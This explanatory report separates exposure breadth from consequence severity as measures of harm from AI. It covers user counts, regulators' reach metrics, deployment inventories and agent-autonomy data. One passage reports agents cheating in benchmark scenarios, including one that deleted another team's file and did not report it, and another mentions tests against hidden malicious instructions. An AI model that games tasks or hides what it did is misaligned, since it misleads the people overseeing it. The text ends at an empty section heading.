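# Exposure breadth and consequence severity as separate dimensions of harm from AI

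## What do exposure breadth and consequence severity mean?

Exposure breadth and consequence severity are two measures of how much harm an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Exposure breadth is the number of distinct people or systems the model reaches in a given period. Consequence severity is the damage done when one contact with the model goes wrong. A model can rank high on either measure and low on the other.

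Suppose a billion people use a chatbot that tells some of them cooked rice keeps a day longer than it does. Most of those people come to no harm, a few are ill for a night, and hardly anyone traces the illness to the chatbot. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a subtler case, in which a model slants how it presents political or social questions. Each conversation does almost no harm, but the effect on what a society believes builds up over millions of them.

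A model that runs a few dozen control rooms where engineers balance a power grid would have few users, but one wrong command could black out a city.

The control-room case is still mostly hypothetical. Utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, but uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. The tools now entering control rooms are mainly advisory. GridCompanion, an assistant from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST, helps staff with their analyses and does not intervene in the grid (VDE, 2026). Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, presents its GridMind system as a co-pilot for operators. Governments nevertheless take the prospect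 of more direct control seriously. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that AI in the systems behind essential public services could drift away from the process it models, or bypass safety steps.

A pilot in California shows how an AI system with few users could still harm many people. The state's main grid operator was the first in the United States to try generative AI in its operations, starting with outage management, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). Industrial News, which carried the same story, adds that the operator balances the grid for 80% of the state. The operator would count as a single system in a measure of exposure breadth. The households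 it serves never receive the model's outputs, so if a bad output led to a blackout, their losses would count under consequence severity.

### Contact, breadth, failure rate and severity

A contact is one occasion on which a person or system receives an output or an action from the model. Breadth is the number of distinct people and systems reached, which can be much smaller than the number of contacts. Suppose the control-room model sends an instruction to each of 40 rooms every five minutes. It makes about 4.2 million contacts a year, but its breadth is 40. A chatbot that four million people each consult once a year makes nearly as many contacts, but its breadth is 100,000 times as large.

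The failure rate is the share of contacts that go wrong, including those that do no damage, such as a wrong answer that the user ignores. A single severity figure for a given use of a model is therefore an average over failures, some of which will be much worse than the average.

Each quantity can change while the others stay the same. If the company behind the rice chatbot launches it in a second country, where people cook and store rice the same way, breadth increases, but the share of wrong answers stays the same and the typical stomach-ache is no worse. If engineers then correct half of the wrong answers, the failure rate halves, but each remaining error does as much damage as before. Severity can change alone when the same people use the same model for a different purpose. If they begin to ask about doses of children's medicine, and the chatbot errs just as often as it did about rice,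 a wrong answer can now put a child in hospital. The number of contacts can also rise alone, when existing users ask more often.

Real deployments are rarely this simple. Expanding to a second country may add a language in which the model makes more mistakes, so that breadth and failure rate rise together. The definitions allow for this and make it possible to say which quantity changed, and by how much.

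The average total damage is the number of contacts, which reflects breadth, multiplied by the failure rate and the severity. Anyone predicting how quickly harm from a newly released model will grow therefore has to say which quantity is growing. Sign-ups can multiply breadth in weeks, while a hospital or a grid operator may take years to give a model work in which an error does great damage. A forecast can be right about either breadth or severity and still be wrong about the total by orders of magnitude.

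### Where the distinction comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes the magnitude of a risk by its scope, intensity and probability. Scope is the size of the group at risk, intensity is how badly each person in the group would fare, and probability is the best current subjective estimate of the chance that the bad outcome happens.

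Bostrom set out scope and intensity as a grid, with rows for personal, local and global scope and columns for "endurable" and "terminal" intensity. Victims of an endurable harm can recover or find ways to cope, while a terminal one kills them or irreversibly wrecks the kind of life they could hope for. Bostrom's personal examples are a stolen car (endurable) and death (terminal), and the local ones are a recession in one country (endurable) and a genocide (terminal). In the global row, the endurable example is the thinning of the ozone layer, and the terminal cell contains an X. The X marks what Bostrom called existential risks, those that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently curtail its potential. Probability is a third dimension, which the grid does not show.

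Exposure breadth is the number of people at risk. Estimating the number of victims from it also requires a failure rate. Bostrom explains scope once as the number of people at risk and once as the number directly affected. The two numbers are the same for an asteroid that ends humanity, but the rice chatbot puts a billion people at risk and makes perhaps some thousands ill, so the grid fits chatbots less well than asteroids.

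One event can also fall into several cells at once. Bostrom gives the example of a world war with conventional weapons, which would be endurable for humanity but terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups. A chatbot's failures may likewise be trivial for nearly all of its users and fatal for a handful. This is a good reason to rate severity for each contact rather than for the user base as a whole, since an overall rating would hide the few fatal cases.

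The United Nations uses a related division to tell companies how much effort a problem deserves and which problem to deal with first. Its Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in June 2011. Under the commentary to Principle 14, companies are to judge the severity of an impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". The UN human rights office's interpretive guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), defines these terms. Scale is the gravity of the impact, and scope is the number of people it affects or will affect. Irremediability covers any limits on the ability to restore those people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before, and money counts as a remedy only so far as it can do that.

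Bostrom included this last idea in intensity, because "endurable" and "terminal" harms differ in whether the victims can recover. Keeping it separate is useful because whether someone can undo a harm often depends on how soon anyone acts. The UN office gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers, who may have moved away to find other jobs by the time the company offers to reinstate them. Similarly, a chatbot user who learns of a wrong answer the same evening may be able to undo more of the harm than one who learns of it after acting on it for a month.

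Unlike ordinary risk assessment, the UN office's approach does not give a severe impact lower priority because it is unlikely. Small size doesn't excuse a company either. A firm with fewer than ten staff has a very high risk profile if it trades minerals from a conflict area with abuses linked to mining. Like the control room, the minerals trader is a small operation with grave consequences, in this case for human rights. But the office's rule is for setting priorities, not for estimating total damage. A company can reasonably deal with the gravest possible impact first and still find that most of the harm it actually does comes from something else.

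Safety engineers usually define risk with two terms. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international standards on product risk, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies this definition to AI. The definition has no separate term for the number of people exposed, so an analyst has to include it in the probability (with more users, someone is more likely to be harmed) or in the severity (with more victims, the outcome is worse). Either choice works for a power tool whose maker assesses one user at a time. For an AI model, both choices obscure the quantity that changes most, since the number of people exposed may grow a hundredfold while the model itself stays the same.

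Disaster researchers treat exposure as a separate factor in risk. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) describes disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury or damage. It defines exposure as the presence of people, housing and other assets in places where the hazard can strike, and vulnerability as whatever makes them more susceptible to it. In a flood, the rising river is the hazard, the houses on the flood plain are the exposure, and mud-brick walls are a vulnerability. Even a strong flood would not be a disaster if the plain were empty.

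*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the scheme to AI and adds a fourth element, response, which includes preventive measures. Its examples of vulnerability include a person's economic conditions and education. Vulnerability also affects severity per contact, which depends on who receives the output as well as on the output itself. The wrong advice about rice means a bad night for a healthy adult, but the result could be much worse for someone with a weak immune system.

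PreventionWeb also distinguishes extensive risk, which comes from frequent events of low severity, from intensive risk, which comes from rarer events of high severity. The chatbot at the start of this section resembles the first and the control rooms the second, up to a point. In the disaster literature, extensive risk arises mainly from highly localised hazards, such as one landslide or one stream flooding, but a low-severity flaw in a popular model is present everywhere people use the model.

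### Words that change their meaning

These literatures use the same words for different quantities, and "scale" causes the most confusion. In the UN triad it means gravity, while "scope" means the number of people affected. In ordinary English "scale" means size or number. The European Union's AI Act uses it that way in its definition of systemic risk, quoted by Röttger and colleagues, which refers to negative effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain". Even the UN office's guide uses the everyday sense when it mentions violations "taking place on a large scale". A sentence such as "the scale of the harm was small" can therefore mean that few people suffered, or that many people suffered a little.

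"Severity" is used almost as inconsistently. Sometimes it means the damage to one person, which Bostrom calls intensity. Sometimes it means the damage from a whole event, as in PreventionWeb's contrast between extensive and intensive risk. The UN definition includes the number of victims as one of three criteria, any of which is enough, so a trivial privacy breach affecting ten million people could count as severe. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, defines severity as how seriously an affected entity suffers, but the entity may be an individual, an organisation or society as a whole. When the entity is society, severity means total damage rather than damage per victim.

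The rough correspondences are these:

| Quantity | Term from here on | Bostrom | United Nations | PreventionWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many people or systems the source of harm can touch | Exposure breadth | Scope | No separate term (scope counts only those affected) | Exposure |
| How bad it is when something goes wrong | Consequence severity | Intensity | Scale, plus irremediability | Depends on hazard and vulnerability |
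| How often it goes wrong | Failure rate | Probability | Probability, with less weight than severity | Part of hazard |

From here on, consequence severity means the damage from one contact that goes wrong, not the damage per person or the total damage. For the chatbot, it is close to damage per person, since one conversation usually has one user. For a control room, one contact may leave a million people without power, and its severity includes all of their losses. Total damage is the sum of the damage from all contacts, and expected harm is the average of that total. This report uses "scale" only when discussing the UN principles, where it means gravity. "Reach" is the regulators' word for breadth, and Röttger and colleagues define it as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They also mention an alternative conception of reach, which they leave outside their study. It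 depends on whether a model works in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare or finance, so it concerns severity.

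## What do user counts and critical-deployment counts measure?

OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users by October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). ChatGPT has 159.1 million search users in the European Union, whom Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call only a slice of its user base there. These figures cover different periods, products or places, and none of them is the number of people who use a particular model, which is what an analyst needs when a model turns out to have a flaw.

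Governments keep lists of AI systems used in public agencies, medicine and other sensitive work. A listed system may be high-stakes, but its entry seldom shows how many people the system affects.

### What makes someone an active user

An active user is someone who has performed a qualifying action in a product at least once in a set period. The company chooses the action and the period. The action may be opening the app, logging in or sending a message. OpenAI says developers can now offer their products "to our collective 1.2B weekly users", but doesn't define who counts as a user. Alphabet, Google's parent company, wrote in its earnings release that the Gemini app had reached one billion users, but specified only in the accompanying presentation that these were monthly active users.

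In an earlier announcement, which CTV News covered, OpenAI said it reached more than a billion active users and more than two million businesses, but didn't say over what period the users were active. The two numbers also overlap, since an employee who uses ChatGPT at work may be counted among the users and their employer among the businesses.

The EU's Digital Services Act has a more exact definition. An active recipient of a search engine is someone who has submitted at least one query and seen information that the service presents in reply. People who only open the page do not count.

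Someone who asks one question a week therefore counts the same as someone who asks 50 a day, although the second person has 350 times as many contacts with the model. The number of prompts is a better guide to contacts. Comscore, a firm that measures audiences, estimated that ChatGPT received 50% of the prompts that Americans sent to seven AI assistants in June 2026, and Gemini 30%. But Rijo notes that Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels or the margins of error. Alphabet reports volume in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and says its models process nearly 32 billion a minute for software developers. One long contract may use as many tokens as a thousand short questions, so token counts cannot be converted into numbers of contacts or people.

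### Weekly, monthly, product and model

If four million people each open a chatbot once a month, a million of them in each week, the monthly count is four million and the weekly count is one million. If the same four million open it every Monday, both counts are four million. A monthly count can't be lower than a weekly count of the same product in the same month, but how much higher it is depends on how often people use the product, and companies publish little about that. Alphabet's October results included no figure for daily use. In July its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Gemini's daily users had tripled in a year, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*, but that growth rate doesn't show how many daily users there were.

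If OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users, it has at least that many monthly users, so it probably has more monthly users than the Gemini app, provided the two companies count in similar ways. The size of the lead is unknown.

Companies count users by product rather than by model, but a product may run several models, and a flaw may be in only one of them. Since October 9, 2026, free Gemini accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three models they could use before. Only paying consumers can use Gemini 4 Argon, a more capable model released that month. If Argon had a dangerous flaw, the Gemini app's billion users would far exceed the number of people exposed, and Alphabet does not say how many subscribers it has.

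One model may also run in several products. Argon is available to the same subscribers in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. In July 2026 AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users and the Gemini app had 950 million. Nobody outside Google knows how many people used both, so the combined number of users could be anywhere from just over a billion, if every Gemini user also used AI Mode, to about 1.95 billion, if there was no overlap. Either total would include people who never used Argon.

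OpenAI's figures have the same defect. An earlier OpenAI post listed more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, over 50 million subscribers, more than two million weekly users of its coding agent Codex, and 15 billion tokens a minute for developers. By late September 2026, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 35 million weekly users, according to 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026), a Chinese news report. Because the newer figure includes ChatGPT Work, the increase is not all growth in Codex. For estimating harm, the 35 million agent users may be a more useful number than the total of 1.2 billion users, because an agent can act on its user's behalf and a wrong action may do damage before anyone reads about it.

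The EU figure looks more rigorous because it was produced for a legal purpose. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, explains that OpenAI supplied it under the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on very large services. The figure is an average over several months, and the European Commission, which publishes it, warns that it has not endorsed the method. The same list gives Google Search 364 million monthly users in the EU and Bing 119 million. These three numbers share a legal definition and a period, so they are easier to compare with one another than with any worldwide total.

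The 159.1 million figure counts monthly users of ChatGPT's search in the EU, while the 1.2 billion figure counts OpenAI's weekly users and is not limited to search, so dividing one by the other (about 13%) does not give the share of OpenAI's users who live in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that ChatGPT does not necessarily search the web when it answers, which is why the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Someone in Lyon who uses ChatGPT every evening to practise Spanish may never have triggered a search, and so may not be among the 159.1 million.

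### How the Joint Research Centre study would measure reach

Röttger and colleagues set out to count users of models rather than users of products. They needed a measure that regulators could apply both to models kept on the developer's own computers and to models that anyone can download and run.

An interaction counts as direct if a person gives the model an input and the model responds. Examples include typing a question into a chatbot, uploading documents for analysis and generating an image. For each model, a provider would report the number of registered users who sent more than N requests within a period T. If the service did not require registration, the provider would count internet addresses instead. Addresses are a noisier measure because they can overcount a person who connects from home, work and a phone, and undercount a household or office that shares one address.

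Röttger and colleagues do not set an exact value for N, but they want it to be higher than one, to exclude one-off trials, and low enough to include casual use. They suggest a month for T. Suppose three million people use a new model most days in March and another ten million try it only once. The model's reach in March is three million if N is five and 13 million if N is zero.

Such a cut-off makes sense for the harm that most concerns Röttger and colleagues, a slant in a model's answers that gradually shifts what people believe, because a person who has asked one question has hardly been exposed to it. It makes less sense for the rice chatbot, where one wrong answer is enough to make someone ill. For harms like this, N should be zero, and the number of requests would be worth reporting too.

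The metric also doesn't depend on what people ask. Röttger and colleagues assume that regulators will know only whether a given user interacted with a given model, and nothing about the content of the conversations. If the same users switched from asking about rice to asking about children's medicine, severity would rise but reach would not change.

#### Business customers and the people behind them

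Users are harder to count when they reach a model through other companies' software. These companies connect to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send requests to the model and receive its answers. A tutoring company that built a homework app this way would have one account with the model's provider, whether 50 pupils used the app or five million. Röttger and colleagues warn that counting API accounts would understate reach by an amount that is hard to quantify and may sometimes be substantial.

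They considered two other ways to count API use and rejected both. One was to count API keys, the passwords that programs use to identify themselves. But a customer can create many keys, and a key does not belong to a particular model. The other was to count calls to the model, but a single customer can make a huge number of them. (For expected harm, a count of calls would be more useful than it is for reach, since each call is roughly one contact.)

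Röttger and colleagues propose requiring whoever runs an interface to report how many users it has. The tutoring company would report its pupils, the model's provider would report the tutoring company as one API user, and the regulator would add up the reports for each model. To spare small firms the paperwork, only companies above a certain size would have to report. They expect a sensible threshold to lie in the thousands of users, which would leave hundreds of companies reporting. If 10,000 apps had 900 users each and none of them had to report, the total would omit nine million users. They expect use to be concentrated in the largest services, which would make the omission small, but acknowledge that very little public information exists on how many users each provider has.

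Some API customers have no user interface to report on. For example, an insurer might run the day's claims through a model overnight and send out decisions in the morning. The model's provider would count the insurer as one API user but would not count the claimants, because they never typed anything into the model.

#### Indirect exposure

Röttger and colleagues deliberately exclude such people. They use the term "indirect exposure" for cases where someone encounters content or decisions that a model influenced, but doesn't use the model. Their examples include reading an article without knowing that AI wrote it, scrolling through a feed that a model arranged, and having a spam filter sort one's email. If indirect exposure counted, they argue, nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model, and reach could no longer distinguish one model from another.

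This is a good reason for a regulator that wants a short list of widely used models, but a weaker one for anyone estimating harm. Exposure breadth includes the claimants, since they receive the model's decisions, and a wrongly rejected claim may harm one of them far more than a bad answer harms the average chatbot user. Reach as Röttger and colleagues measure it is therefore a lower bound on breadth. For a chatbot, the bound is fairly close to actual breadth, since most people who receive its answers asked for them. For a model that works mainly behind the scenes, the bound may be close to zero.

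#### Double counting

Adding up reports from many companies can also make the total too high. Röttger and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A person may use the same model through two companies' products and appear in both reports. A company may count someone twice if it doesn't notice that their chat page and API accounts belong to the same person. When an API customer runs an app, the customer counts as one user in addition to the app's users.

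They expect the overall effect to be negligible. That is surely right for the API customer, which adds one to a total that may run into millions, but it is less obvious for people who use several products. Rijo's article on the EU figures gives ChatGPT, Reddit and the games platform Roblox a combined reach of 262.9 million, which is the sum of their separate counts, so a teenager who uses all three is counted three times. The user counts of several popular apps that run on one model would overlap in the same way.

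How much duplicates matter depends on the purpose of the count. A model with 40 million users clears a threshold of a few million even if half of them are duplicates. Duplicates also do not distort an estimate of expected harm based on contacts, because each conversation is a separate chance for something to go wrong. They matter most when estimating how many different people a flawed model could have misled, and that estimate might be off by a factor of two.

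#### Why not use downloads or surveys?

Download counts are public for models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, but one download may serve a student for an afternoon or a company that runs the model for millions of customers. Röttger and colleagues also reject marks of approval from programmers, search volumes, academic citations and news coverage. All of these reflect popularity in some sense, but none shows how many people used a model in a given month, how many of them were in the EU, or when a once-popular model fell out of use. Some do not exist for models that developers keep to themselves, and others are easy to manipulate.

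Surveys have a different weakness. People know that they use ChatGPT, but few know which model answered them, much less which version. The authority would also have to survey a large, representative sample every month or so, at considerable cost. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the numbers have to come from the providers, who mostly have them already. Surveys could still help with broader questions that don't require knowing the model, such as how many people use AI for medical advice.

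### What one entry in a deployment inventory stands for

Röttger and colleagues leave deployment in critical settings out of their metric, and no official worldwide count of such deployments exists. The nearest equivalents are lists that governments keep for other purposes, and each list has its own unit of counting.

The US government publishes an inventory of AI in federal agencies. Each entry is a "use case", meaning one purpose for which an agency uses or plans to use AI, such as transcribing interviews or sorting benefit claims. Agencies also report how far each use case has progressed and whether it is "high-impact", which applies when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. This label is closer to a measure of consequence severity than anything in the user counts, but it is yes-or-no, so a tool that could delay a payment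 gets the same label as one that could contribute to a death.

A trial with a dozen employees in one office would fill one row of the inventory, and so would a system that checks faces at airports across the country. The number of rows is therefore a poor measure of risk, though this format is reasonable for a list meant to tell the public what agencies do with AI. The total also depends on reporting rules. It rose from about 700 in 2023 to more than 1,700 in 2024, partly because agencies reported more fully after the government changed its instructions. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to contribute.

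The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a list of medical devices that use AI. Each entry is an authorisation to sell a device. The FDA had authorised more than 1,000 devices by January 2025, many for reading medical images. An authorised device may be used in hundreds of hospitals, or its maker may never have sold one. A company that substantially changes its product may need a new authorisation, so one product line can appear twice. The list also omits much medical AI. For example, a doctor who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a drug interaction isn't using an authorised device, but a wrong answer could hurt the patient just as badly.

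The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems. Each entry covers a system that a provider puts on the market for a particular purpose, with separate entries for public authorities that use one. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires providers to describe what the system is for and name the countries where it is available, but not to state how many people it affects. The public database also omits systems that help run electricity, water or road traffic, which go into national registers, and systems for policing and border control, which go into a section that the public cannot see.

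These lists may not show which entries depend on the same model. Twenty agencies might each buy a differently named product from a different supplier, with every product sending its requests to one model. An inventory would have 20 rows, which a reader could easily mistake for 20 independent systems.

### One hospital network, counted five ways

An imaginary network of 12 hospitals buys access to a model through an API. The model reads referral letters from family doctors and places patients on the waiting list in order of urgency. About 3,000 staff members can also type questions to it about a letter. In a year, it handles one letter for each of a million patients.

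| What someone counts | One unit | Result for the network |
|---|---|---|
| API customers of the model's provider | An account | 1 |
| Users under the Joint Research Centre metric | A person who sends the model requests | Up to 3,000 |
| Entries in a deployment inventory | A purpose for which an organisation uses AI | 1 |
| Hospitals | A site where the model works | 12 |
| Patients | A person whose place on the list the model sets | 1,000,000 |

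Every figure in the table is correct. If each of the 12 hospitals signed its own contract, the provider would have 12 customers and an inventory might have 12 entries, but the patients, the model and the mistakes would be the same. If the network closed the question box, the number of users would fall from 3,000 to zero, but the patients would be as exposed as before.

If the model sets the waiting list by itself, it acts on each patient directly, and exposure breadth is at least a million. If it only suggests an order and a nurse decides, its outputs go to the nurses, so breadth is at most a few thousand. A patient who waits too long because a nurse accepted a bad suggestion then counts under consequence severity. An analyst can use either description, as long as they don't count the same million patients twice, once as contacts and again as victims of each contact.

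### What the counts leave out

A second network could have the same number of hospitals, staff and patients, and so the same figures in every row of the table. Its model is only allowed to recommend an order, and its nurses still read every letter, so if the model fails, the network can return to its old procedure the same afternoon. The first network's model can also cancel appointments. Its nurses stopped reading the letters two years ago and new staff have never learned to do it, so the network has no procedure to return to if the model fails.

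The two networks differ in permissions (what the model may do without asking), dependence and fallback. Permissions and dependence together make up integration depth, which is how far an organisation relies on a model's outputs and lets the model act without a check. User counts don't include this information, and inventories usually include little of it, such as a note that a system is a pilot. Yet the same failure could disrupt the second network for an afternoon and leave the first with months of wrongly ordered appointments.

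The counts also leave out the failure rate, which can vary widely between models that look interchangeable to a buyer. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

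Cheating here means finding a shortcut that makes a task look finished, or reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, repeated each variant five times, and averaged the results.

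If a company gave 10,000 such tasks to agents, it could expect about 80 cases of cheating at the lower rate and 6,280 at the higher one. The company's entry in an inventory and its number of users would be the same in both cases.

These percentages are not failure rates for real workplaces, because Gray Swan's average gives each of the 25 scenarios equal weight, while a real company might encounter one of them every day and the rest never. The margins of error are also wide because there are so few scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so how it ranks against models with similar scores is uncertain. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is much harder to explain by chance.

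A model that rarely fails in one way may fail often in another. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in a different Gray Swan test, which measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. That result might matter more to the hospital network than the cheating rate, since its model reads letters from outside all day.

Rates also vary between models of the same brand. In the cheating test, Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, both far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. To estimate how many of the Gemini app's billion users encountered a given failure, an analyst would need to know how many used each model and what they asked it to do, but Alphabet doesn't publish this information.

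## What determines how much damage one contact can do?

The damage from a failed contact depends on the model's permissions and the available fallback, which user counts don't measure. It also depends on whether the model advises or acts, whether anyone can reverse the result, how vulnerable the affected person or system is, how soon someone notices the error, and how many others depend on the system the model touched. Most of these factors belong to the deployment rather than the model, so a buyer can't infer consequence severity from a model's test scores.

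### Advice and action

A wrong suggestion does damage only if someone follows it. A hiker who asks a chatbot for a route across a moor may notice that the route runs through a reservoir and decide not to take it. If the same model steers a delivery robot, the robot may drive into the water before anyone checks the route.

A couple of years ago, most people could use AI models only as chatbots that answered questions, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). Agents now write and run code, manage files and complete tasks across several applications, with less human oversight. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator to observer. An observer may be able to stop an agent, but often only after it has done something wrong.

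Advice can be more dangerous than an agent's actions. Someone who asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take is the only check on the answer, and may miss a mistake because they don't know the right dose. An agent that reorders printer paper could run unsupervised for years and do no worse than order too much.

### Permissions and reversibility

An agent's permissions limit the damage it can do. A travel-booking agent that may spend up to $300 without asking can waste $300 on a bad booking. If it has an unlimited company card, it could misread one date and send a whole sales team to the wrong trade fair. In the Gray Swan scenario where an agent deleted another team's file, read-only access would have prevented the loss, but it would not have stopped the agent from copying a confidential file into a public report.

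The damage depends partly on whether it can be reversed. If an agent moves 10,000 photographs into the wrong folder, one command can move them back, but if it deletes them and there is no backup, they are lost. Many mistakes can be reversed only for a limited time or at a price. A traveller whose flight an agent wrongly cancelled can rebook it until the plane leaves, perhaps at twice the fare. A leak is harder to reverse because people who have read the information will still know it.

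### Vulnerability and dependents

When a debt-collection chatbot takes the same payment twice, a well-off customer has to make an irritated phone call, but a customer with no savings may lose the rent money.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the Dutch tax authority used a risk-prediction system that wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud. The authority stopped their payments, and thousands of households fell into debt. The same false accusation would have done much less damage to people who could live without the benefit.

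Damage also depends on how vulnerable the affected system is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another. The 272 experts they surveyed most often picked information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors.

The damage from one contact can depend more on how many others rely on a system than on the system itself. A coding agent that breaks a student's website inconveniences the student, but if it puts the same bug into a software component that thousands of programs use, all of them may fail. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs in October 2026 after researchers used AI to find vulnerabilities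 in a popular programming language. The researchers were looking for flaws to fix, but an attacker's agent that found them first could have reached all of those sites.

### Time to notice, and something to fall back on

How much damage one contact can do depends on how fast the damage grows before anyone notices the error. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Hoffmann and Frase, its model struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians and so recognised this one too late. Anyone correcting that error had seconds to do it. If a model files invoices under the wrong supplier, its owner has until the end of the month to fix them, and waiting only makes the list of corrections longer.

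Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how long agents work before a person checks on them. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. New users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. But the experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

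Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That suits software, where people can test a change and undo it, but not irreversible actions such as emailing a customer, because stepping in afterward can't undo the email.

A fallback shortens a disruption once someone has noticed it. If a taxi firm still employs a dispatcher with a radio, that person can take over within minutes when the dispatch model starts sending every car to the same suburb, but this doesn't help passengers who have already missed their trains.

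### One model in two jobs

Suppose a company with 4,000 employees receives 10,000 payroll requests a year, such as new bank details or overtime claims. A model turns each request into a payroll entry and gets 1% of them wrong, so it makes 100 errors a year.

The company first uses the model as a drafting aid. A clerk reads every draft and catches 90 of the 100 errors. The other ten cost an average of $200 each to fix, or $2,000 in total. Spread over all 100 errors, that is $20 each, not counting the clerk's time.

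Then the company gives the model write access and moves the clerk to other work. All 100 errors reach the payroll, and they cost more to fix, say $500 each, because nobody notices until an employee complains after payday. The total rises to $50,000 and the average severity from $20 to $500, even though the model and its failure rate have not changed.

Write access also makes a rarer and worse error possible. Suppose one of the 100 errors applies a single employee's pay cut to all 4,000 employees, and repairing it costs $100 per person. That error alone costs $400,000, about eight times as much as the other 99 together. A clerk reviewing a draft of the change would probably have noticed that it listed 4,000 names.

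The drafting aid's safety depends on how attentive the clerk is. If the clerk tires of reading correct drafts and starts catching half of the errors instead of 90%, the average severity rises from $20 to $100.

### How consequential are the actions of real agents?

Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, in what is most likely the largest public study of what agents do. A tool call is a model's use of an outside program, for example to change a file or send a message. Claude classified each call because privacy limits prevented staff from reading the underlying data.

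Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval.

These shares are reassuring about the typical action, but 0.8% of a million calls is still 8,000 irreversible actions. Most of them may have been harmless, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. How many of them had a human involved matters more, and the published shares are consistent with any number from zero to 8,000.

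The figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. However, customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Involvement fell with task complexity, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

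Claude also scored each call for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. The two scores often diverged. Sending automatic meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk, and moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. An agent with little autonomy can therefore do more damage than one with a lot, if it handles more dangerous things. Some of these actions may have been simulations, and Anthropic believes many in the riskiest groups were security tests.

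The most important gap for consequence severity is that Anthropic excluded groups with too few customers, to protect privacy. A model used by a handful of power-grid control rooms is the sort of deployment this would exclude. Software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to find and undo, made up nearly half of the calls. Long coding sessions also weigh heavily in a sample of individual calls, because each session contains many calls.

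The data cover one provider from late 2025 to early 2026. Anthropic expected riskier and more autonomous uses to become more common as agents spread beyond software, so the 0.8% figure applies to an early stage of adoption.

### The Medicare breach

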